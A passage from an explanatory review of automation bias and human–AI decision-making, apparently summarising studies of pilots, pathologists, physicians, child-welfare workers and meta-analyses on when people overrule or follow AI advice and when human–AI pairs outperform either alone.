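This matters for alarms because their mistakes are easy to notice. In the example at the start of this section, the machine is right in 9,495 of 10,000 cases, but in 9,405 of those it correctly gives no alarm, and the operator has no reason to notice. Of the 585 alarms she hears, 495 are false.

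Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, and then offered the same advice to everyone, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

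The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes, and in most of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not seen the model's results also tended to choose the model. Logg and colleagues also found a weaker preference for the algorithm when people chose between it and their own estimate instead of a stranger's. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living largely disregarded the algorithm's advice, which made their estimates less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

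People may also reject correct advice for other reasons. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and that they underestimate a machine's accuracy even after seeing the statistics. The article also claims that people trust human advice more than identical machine advice. Logg and colleagues' results contradict that as a general rule, and Howard and colleagues found no difference for face-matching labels.

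### When an override is justified

An override is a final decision that goes against the machine's advice. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a good override in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. The forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for the injury, so the sensible prediction is now that he will stay at home.

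Meehl meant this as a narrow exception. The broken leg justifies overruling the formula because it is a definite fact that the formula leaves out, and it changes the answer almost completely. If the professor merely looks tired, his chance of going may drop from 90% to 80%, and the best bet is still that he will go. Meehl worried that clinicians find such exceptions too often.

Suppose a machine gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. One reviewer overrides it 20 times, correcting eight of its ten mistakes but reversing 12 correct decisions, so the total falls to 86. A more cautious reviewer overrides it eight times and corrects five mistakes, which raises the total to 92. When both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overriding improves the total only if the machine is wrong in more than half the cases the reviewer chooses to override. Such cases are harder to find when the machine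 is more accurate.

A missed case and a false alarm often do different amounts of harm, so being right more than half the time is not enough to justify dismissing alerts. A doctor who dismissed every alert from Epic's first sepsis model would have been right about 88% of the time, but one missed case can do far more harm than seven unnecessary examinations.

Whether overriding a computer's forecast helps may depend on the size of the change. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Robert Fildes and colleagues of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies. Small adjustments by staff tended to make the computer's forecast worse, while large ones tended to improve it. Perhaps people make large changes when they know something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when the number just seems a bit off.

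Baek and colleagues' own experiment was a stock-ordering game with 69 participants. A formula recommended each order from past demand and the expected delivery time. On a profit scale, the formula scored 0.376 alone and 0.466 when people had the final say. A language model that could adjust the formula's recommendation scored 0.482 alone and 0.534 when people had the final say. Some shipments in the game never arrived, which, like the broken leg, is a plain fact with a large effect on the right decision. People stepped in when the language model failed to detect that an order was lost.

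## Acceptance of wrong recommendations

In some experiments, people have followed a machine's wrong advice even though the correct information was on the screen. Acting on a wrong recommendation is called an error of commission. Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that the machine did not report.

Errors of commission and omission differ in whether the machine gave the person a recommendation to follow, though the harm may be the same. Suppose a border officer lets an impostor through. If the software had labelled the two faces "same person", she made an error of commission. If the software only flags suspicious pairs and did not flag this one, she made an error of omission. A wrong recommendation at least shows her that there is something to check, unlike a missing alert.

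### Flight simulations

Much of this research began in aviation. For *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots used to computerised displays to fly simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a study of 80 students that better separates the effect of the machine from ordinary inattention. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

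The eight flights included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the same six. So boredom or a difficult task cannot explain most of the misses. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

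The aid still improved the students' overall score. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, students with the aid got 83 right and students without it got 72. This gain of 11 outweighed the roughly six extra errors on the other 12 events. However, the average score with the aid was 88.7 out of 100, so the students' own monitoring added almost nothing to the 88 they would have scored by only following the aid.

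### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias, and more than one may apply at once. The table gives a result that would support each cause.

| Proposed cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Reduced checking | People who look at the raw information avoid the error |
| Anchoring on the machine's answer | People who have seen all the information still move towards the machine's answer |
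| Weak knowledge of the task | Errors are concentrated among people who could not judge the case well alone |
| Workload | Errors increase when people have more to do and the machine stays the same |
| Diffused responsibility | Errors fall when one person has to answer for the result |

Students in Skitka's first study seem to have accepted wrong instructions because they checked the gauges less, since a glance at the right gauge would have shown that an instruction was wrong. The study did not record where students looked, so some may have seen the gauge and believed the aid anyway.

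The students were busy steering, so workload may have contributed. However, the aid did not improve their steering, which suggests that it did not free their attention for that task, and both groups found the work equally hard. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) notes that people make these errors even when they have only one task, and that the difficulty of checking the machine's answer matters more than the number of tasks. For example, a radiologist with a single scan may find it very hard to tell whether the software is right.

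The evidence on responsibility is mixed. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had already done. In the same study, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, according to the published correlations, though the interpretation in Skitka's text is the opposite. The simplest explanation for the published correlations is that students who checked more often caught more of the aid's mistakes, and so knew about them.

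Skitka's second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so we cannot tell whether they left the watching to their partner, trusted the aid or were busy. In a parallel NASA study, professional crews of two also made these errors, but the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

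Warning students about both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of events they missed. This suggests that the two errors have partly different causes. Students can check an instruction they doubt by looking at one gauge, but to catch events the aid doesn't report, they have to keep watching everything.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

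Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards an answer they have already seen. It is easiest to measure when the answer is a number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Doctors need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

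The experts judged 20 images on their own. After a two-week break, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI was a working program that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Researchers often measure the influence of advice with this formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

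If an expert first says 30%, sees that the AI says 60% and settles on 45%, the weight on the AI's estimate is 15/30 = 0.5. In a statistical model that Rosbach and colleagues fitted to all 560 final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues treat this as evidence of an anchoring bias, but averaging two estimates is often sensible. They cite the view that giving advice a weight of about 0.5 is reasonable when it is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because the round with the AI always came second. The experts also moved towards the AI, though less strongly,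 when its estimate was worse than their own. This made them less accurate, but they could not know for certain which images the AI had got wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, an expert crossed this threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The paper also reports an automation bias rate of 7%, which is those 38 cases as a share of all 560 estimates, not the share of correct judgements that the AI overturned.

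The 7% is 38 of 560 cases. Many of the 560 could not have counted as automation bias, because the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was already wrong. The rate among the remaining cases must therefore be higher. If there were 150 of them, for example, it would be about 25%.

The 25% line also means that a small change can count as an error of commission while a much larger one does not. If the true figure is 30%, an expert who moves from 26% to 24% after seeing a low AI estimate has made an error of commission. If the true figure is 80%, an expert who moves from 75% to 40% has not, although this change makes the estimate far less accurate.

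Overturned judgements were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown, 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, so Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. With only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread in both, this difference could easily be due to chance. The better evidence is that, across all the images, a measure of reliance that runs from 0 to 1 rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure.

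The experts' reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience (under five years, five to ten, ten to fifteen, and more than fifteen). This fits the idea that weak knowledge of the task contributes to automation bias, though only two of the experts had less than five years' experience. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when software disagreed with them. That isn't necessarily a fault, since less experienced physicians are probably wrong more often and have more to gain from changing their minds.

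### Physicians and false labels

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors who follow bad advice notice when patients do not respond as predicted. Its two experiments involved a total of 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease and decided whether to give each one a made-up drug. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

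The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| Drug and label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
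|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment choices made the false labels look true. On average, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and about 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. At those rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover but only about 14 in the second, because fewer of them got the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare recovery among treated patients only, and with so few of them, a real difference between the groups would be hard to rule out.

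The ratings in the second experiment are harder to defend. The average physician left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 recover, the same proportion as among those who got the drug. Yet the physicians rated the drug 47 on average for this group.

The AI labels explain only part of this. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway, and the experiment had no group of physicians who saw the patients without labels. The effect of the labels shows in the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings. In earlier experiments by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes when they saw similar false labels that the instructions did not attribute to an AI. The physicians may therefore have been deferring to an official-looking classification rather than to AI in particular. How often they gave the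 drug did not clearly depend on their attitudes to AI or how reliable they thought it was.

Vinas and colleagues also consider the more charitable explanation that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. This is a good reason to treat the two groups differently at first, but a weaker defence of the final ratings, because by then the physicians had seen what happened to 60 patients.

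### Why rare failures are hard to catch

As a machine becomes more reliable, people may catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes, which is sometimes called the reliability paradox. One reason is that the mistakes become rare, and people in Wolfe's visual search experiment missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare. The participants had no advice from a machine, so the experiment supports the paradox only by analogy.

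Trust may add to the problem. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review, which found that a more accurate machine can strengthen its users' trust until they stop examining its answers critically. But people can trust a machine this way without overrating it. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, and they still missed many of the events it didn't announce.

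*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how automation turns operators from active controllers into supervisors who rarely have to step in. Even operators who notice a failure may struggle to work out what went wrong and what to do. The failures that remain in a well-developed system may also be harder to recognise, because its designers have already fixed the obvious ones.

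A more reliable machine can still be safer when its user catches a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose a machine makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 cases and its user catches 80% of them, so that 100 get through. If a better machine makes 200 mistakes and its user catches 60% of them, only 80 get through. The better machine leads to worse final decisions only if the user catches less than 50% of its mistakes. At 40%, for example, 120 get through.

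*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that people may do worse with an automated aid than without it when the aid is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time. They often keep using such an aid anyway, because it saves effort they need for other tasks.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the pay needed to keep people checking carefully rises sharply as an AI improves. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of each check at one dollar and gets a bonus for every mistake she finds. If she finds every mistake, the bonus needed to cover her effort is ten dollars when one answer in ten is wrong, and a thousand dollars when one in a thousand is wrong. A manager could pay for every check instead, but would have trouble telling a careful reviewer from one who clicks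 "approve" without looking, because at that lower error rate the careless reviewer would still be right 999 times out of 1,000.

### When it makes sense to check less

Checking takes time, and some of it is wasted. Ignoring the risk that the person changes a correct answer, a check is worthwhile when

chance of a mistake × chance that the check corrects it × harm from the mistake > cost of the check.

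Suppose a check takes two minutes and corrects 80% of mistakes. If the machine is wrong once in 100 cases, checking is worthwhile when a mistake does more harm than the loss of 2/(0.01 × 0.8) = 250 minutes. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the threshold rises to 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours. At that error rate, a clerk could reasonably stop checking address labels, but a pharmacist would still need to check doses of a drug that is lethal in the wrong amount.

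The average failure rate can also mislead. The language model that compared SUVs did well on routine questions but often gave the wrong cargo space for one vehicle. A user who knew this could have checked the answers it affected and accepted the rest. Otherwise, she would have to either check every answer or accept the risk of errors without knowing where they were likely.

A missed failure does not by itself prove that someone was careless. In Skitka's first study, students had to watch the map and every gauge for more than an hour to catch all six unannounced events, and a student with a mostly accurate aid would understandably watch less closely. Following a wrong instruction is harder to justify, even though mistakes in the simulator hurt nobody, because the student knew from the instruction which gauge or part of the map to check, and checking took a moment.

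### Child-welfare workers who overruled a faulty score

People at work are sometimes much better at resisting wrong advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a program that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20, based on how likely a child is to be taken into care or to be the subject of another report. If the program put the risk of being taken into care at 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

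The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the program had calculated some scores from incomplete information. Most of the scores were still right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to change whether the program flagged a case for mandatory investigation.

The workers' decisions changed after they began using the program, so they were not ignoring the scores. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is much stronger evidence of good judgement than a high override rate, because someone who distrusts every score will also override the wrong ones.

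The workers could do this because, besides seeing the score, they heard what the caller reported and could look up the family's welfare and criminal records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) points out in a summary of the study that those records contained the correct history that the program had miscalculated. A worker who saw several earlier investigations in the file could tell that a low score looked wrong without knowing about the fault. The missing history is like the broken leg in Meehl's example. The pathologists had no comparable information, because they looked at the same image as the AI and a second look could only repeat a difficult judgement.

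The study is limited evidence that the workers made better decisions. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the program should have calculated, whether or not it reflected the child's actual risk. The workers and the corrected program also relied on many of the same records, so they would tend to agree even when both were wrong about the risk.

Call workers may also have been readier than a pilot or a radiologist to doubt the system because their task is forecasting. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, where someone could in principle find out the right answer at the time. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do, where people expect some predictions to fail.

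People may also resist mistakes in one direction more than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that other people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. A study of only one kind of mistake would have been misleading about how independent the judges were.

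### Measuring automation bias

A wrong final answer shows automation bias only if the person would have been right without the AI. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice on 100 cases, and people who see the advice get 40 of them wrong. If similar people without the AI would get 30 of the same cases wrong, the advice has added ten mistakes. Cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so counting all 40 mistakes as automation bias would greatly exaggerate the effect of the advice.

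A comparison group without the machine solves part of this problem. Skitka's first study had one, which is why its result for omission errors is convincing. Participants missed 41% of events with the aid and 3% without it. But a comparison between groups shows only the overall change. If the advice caused mistakes in some people and prevented them in others, the two effects would partly cancel out, and the comparison would not show whose judgement the machine had overturned.

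Recording each person's own answer first, as Rosbach and colleagues did, shows which judgements changed, but not whether the AI changed them. An expert who estimates 27% one day might well estimate 23% two weeks later without any AI, crossing the 25% cutoff by chance. The study had no second round without the AI, so nobody knows how many of the 38 overturned judgements would have changed anyway. One rough check is to count how often experts abandoned a correct first answer when the AI was also right, since bad advice cannot have caused those mistakes.

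Experiments that ask for a first answer just before showing the advice leave less time for people to change their minds on their own, but they also mean that people have examined the case and committed to an answer before they see the advice. In ordinary work, the advice often comes first, and people may never examine the case closely. These experiments can therefore show how far advice sways people who have already examined the case, but they will tend to underestimate how many mistakes happen because people don't examine it.

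## When a person with an AI is more accurate than either alone

Researchers use two standards to judge whether a person benefits from working with an AI. The easier one to meet, often called augmentation, is that the person is more accurate with the AI than without it. The other, synergy, is that the person with the AI is more accurate than either alone. A doctor who makes fewer mistakes with an AI than without it meets the first standard but might not meet the second, because the AI might have made even fewer mistakes if nobody had overruled it.

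Many studies can test only the easier standard, which is whether a person with an AI is more accurate than a person alone. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, had no group in which the program decided by itself. Its results show that AI can improve screening, but not whether radiologists with the program are more accurate than the program alone. In the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, the physicians with the model met neither the easier standard nor the harder one of also being more accurate than the model alone.

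Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, accept that the easier standard, whether a person with an AI does better than the person alone, makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine. For example, a hospital that needs a doctor's signature on every diagnosis mainly wants to know whether the software helps her. Comparing their joint accuracy with the software's alone is still useful, because it shows how much good advice she doesn't use.

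### What happens on average

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well the person performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To compare experiments that used different scales, they calculated Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

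On average, people did better with an AI than without one (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with an AI would beat about 74% of people working alone. But the person and the AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination. It uses the score of either the person or the AI, whichever was higher in each experiment, and sometimes that score was higher only by chance. This inflates the score that the combination is compared with, especially when the person and the AI are about equally good.

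Most of the systems in those experiments were simple classifiers that predate current language models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI and uses 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them missing from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, so fewer than one in ten could be used to measure synergy.

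The agreement between two almost separate sets of studies is reassuring. However, AI agents found the papers for the second analysis, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. They also excluded preprints, so the newest models are probably under-represented.

Operational decisions are the kind of task in which combining a person with an AI is less promising. In the 2024 analysis, tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options had a synergy score of −0.27, while tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, had a score of +0.19. The positive score is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two scores is unlikely to be. Results also varied greatly within each kind of task, and almost none of that variation came from sampling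 error, so a hospital can't use the average to predict how its own staff will do.

### Which side is stronger

Much of the variation depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54) but much better than the person alone (g = 0.74).

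Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that the person's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's and that people kept any answer on which the two agreed. For the reviews, the person and the AI would both be right 40% of the time and would disagree 48% of the time. To reach 69% overall accuracy, people must have settled about 60% of those disagreements correctly, compared with 69% if they had always followed the AI. For the birds, they must have settled about 86% correctly, compared with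 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

People needed to be more selective on the reviews than on the birds to beat the AI, but they were less selective. However, the two tasks also differ in other ways, and people's skill at identifying birds was not randomly assigned.

*Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment* (Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield, 2024) reviews 44 articles about controlled experiments with experts, most of them physicians. It concludes that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone when both perform at similarly high levels. If one is much weaker, it has far more chances to mislead the other than to correct it.

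### Eight patterns

An average score can't show whether people rejected good advice or accepted bad advice. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) separate these two errors in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* by recording whether the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right or wrong. This gives eight combinations, which they call reliance patterns.

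The table gives the counts from two of the seven medical studies in the analysis. In one, radiologists classified knee injuries on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. In the other, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in 504 video clips of the bowel with help from a real AI tool. In both, the doctors gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision.

| First judgement | AI's advice | Final decision | What the doctor did | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
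|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a shared mistake | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Corrected a shared mistake | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected correct advice | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted correct advice | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
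| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned a shared correct answer | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a shared correct answer | 947 | 6,464 |

The condition for synergy follows from comparing the rows. Suppose first that the doctor never changes an answer on which she and the AI agree. Her final decisions can then differ from the AI's advice only when she overrides it. She beats the AI if

wrong advice rejected > correct advice rejected.

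Her final decisions can differ from her own first judgements only when she gives way to the AI. She beats her unaided self if

correct advice accepted > wrong advice accepted.

When a doctor and an AI disagree, the doctor must be right in more than half of the cases where she keeps her own answer, and the AI must be right in more than half of the cases where she switches to its answer. Campagner and colleagues prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for the pair to be more accurate than either alone, as long as the doctor keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, only the first condition needs checking, because a pair that is more accurate than the AI is then also more accurate than the doctor.

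Doctors do sometimes change an answer that the AI agrees with. The general formula for the gain over the AI, in number of correct decisions, is

(wrong advice rejected − correct advice rejected) + (shared mistakes corrected − shared correct answers abandoned).

The gain over the person alone has the same second bracket, and its first bracket is correct advice accepted minus wrong advice accepted.

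In the knee study, the radiologists overrode the AI 440 times. They were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, a net loss of 36 correct decisions. They lost another ten by changing answers on which they and the AI agreed. They finished with 1,196 correct decisions out of 1,548, or 77%, while the AI had 1,242, or 80%. The AI still helped them a little, since their first judgements were right 76% of the time. These exact counts need some caution, because the paper describes 12 radiologists judging 120 scans each, which would give only 1,440 decisions.

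The endoscopists' final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for their first judgements and 73% for the AI. They overrode the AI 1,205 times and were right 954 times and wrong 251 times, a net gain of 703 correct answers over the AI. They gained another 72 by changing answers with which the AI had agreed. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right 827 times and wrong 540 times. About a fifth of their improvement on their first judgements came from changing the agreed answers, and they may have made some of those corrections simply because they looked at the clip again.

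### Is there a dominance trap?

In three of the seven studies, doctors working with an AI were more accurate than either alone. In the other four they were not, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its mistakes. They warn that over-reliance on the AI will make people intervene less than they should.

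| Study | Doctor alone | AI alone | Together | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | 21 | 46 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | 12 | 71 |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | 75 | 376 |
| Inflamed bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | 61 | 184 |
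| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 | 5 | 38 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 | 141 | 174 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 | 540 | 827 |

The counts don't fit that explanation. In each of the four failures (the first four rows), doctors rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The ratio was lowest in the inflamed-bowel study, at nearly six to one (350 against 61). When the doctors' first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer between 85% and 91% of the time. The endoscopists in the colorectal study, who did achieve synergy, kept theirs only 64% of the time. Doctors in the failed studies were already correcting the AI, and their main problem was that they also kept their own wrong answers.

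A stronger AI can prevent synergy even if people respond to its advice in the same way. In the inflamed-bowel and ulcerative-colitis studies, doctors rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, about two-thirds of the time. When the doctor and the AI disagreed in the colitis study, the doctor's first answer was right in 635 cases and the AI's in 519. In the inflamed-bowel study, the doctor was right in 397 and the AI in 534. Rejecting correct advice therefore did more damage in the inflamed-bowel study, because the AI was right more often than the doctors when they disagreed.

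Campagner and colleagues recommend making people engage more critically with a strong AI. In these four studies, that might have led doctors to reject even more of the AI's correct advice. When doctors disagreed with the AI, they needed a better way to tell whether they were likely to be wrong.

The studies are a poor test of complacency, though, because the doctors had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. In many workplaces the AI's answer comes first, and automation bias may then be the larger problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. This experiment is much closer to the trap that Campagner and colleagues describe.

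### Evidence counted twice

Even someone who weighs advice carefully gains little from it if she already knows what the advice is based on. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express the effect of an AI on a person's decisions as the difference between two quantities:

benefit = value of what the AI adds to the person's own knowledge − cost of combining the two badly.

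The first term can be close to zero even when the AI is very accurate. A program that summarises an X-ray may be useful to a nurse who can't read one, but give almost no new information to a radiologist who has just read it.

One of their examples shows how much a second source can add if it is separate from the first. One patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from one of them, when the other's result is unknown, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient using unrelated evidence, the chance rises to 83%.

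If the AI has instead read the same X-ray as the doctor and always flags the same patients, its flag adds no information, and the chance that a flagged patient is ill is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83%. If she treats everyone flagged by both, about 14 in 15 of the people she treats will be healthy. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

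Amin and colleagues build a general model of this mistake. The person and the AI each draw on a common pool of cues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The model measures accuracy as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error, so that a higher number is better. If *p* is the precision of what everyone knows about such cases beforehand, *h* that of the person's own evidence and *a* that of the AI, then the average squared error of someone who neglects the overlap is

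1/(*p* + *h* + *a*) + 2 × overlap × *a*/(*p* + *h* + *a*)².

The first part is the error she would make if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the penalty for the overlap.

The table applies the formula to a case in which *p* and *h* are both 1 and the person already has two-thirds of the AI's cues. Lower numbers are better. The last column shows how well someone could do by allowing for the overlap correctly.

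| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Person who combines perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

With the weakest AI, the person who double-counts is slightly less accurate than she would be alone, even though its advice contains real information. With the middle one, she is more accurate than either she or the AI would be alone. With the strongest, she is more accurate than she would be alone, but less accurate than the AI would be alone.

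Whatever the numbers, an AI's advice reduces a person's error if fewer than half of its cues are already familiar to her, even if the AI is weak. If more than half are familiar, a weak AI increases her error, and only one that is accurate enough reduces it. There is also a limit to how many cues can be familiar before the person and the AI together can no longer be more accurate than either alone. That limit depends on the numbers, and in this example it is three-quarters.

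Amin and colleagues conclude that an AI that keeps improving will eventually do better alone than with a person who keeps double-counting. This conclusion applies to people who never learn to correct that mistake. Accuracy in the last column is higher than the AI's in every row, though only slightly in the last row. The model also assumes that the person knows exactly how accurate the AI is and makes only this one mistake. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real jobs to future research.

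Radiologists seem to make mistakes when they combine AI predictions with their own readings. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. Amin and colleagues add that the predictions made diagnoses worse in some circumstances. The software is now several years old, so the experiment can't show how much a current system would help. The findings about reasoning errors are less likely to be out of date, because they concern how radiologists use a second opinion.

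The two errors need different corrections. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more might fix the first, but it would also make them more confident whenever the AI repeated something they had already taken into account.

### Why accuracy figures are not enough

Whether doctors and software are more accurate together than either is alone depends partly on whether they get the same cases wrong, so a hospital cannot predict it from their separate accuracy rates. Suppose each is right in 80 of 100 cases. If they get the same 20 cases wrong, they never disagree, and nobody can improve on 80 by choosing between them. If their errors do not overlap, they disagree on 40 cases, and someone who always chose the correct answer would get all 100 right.

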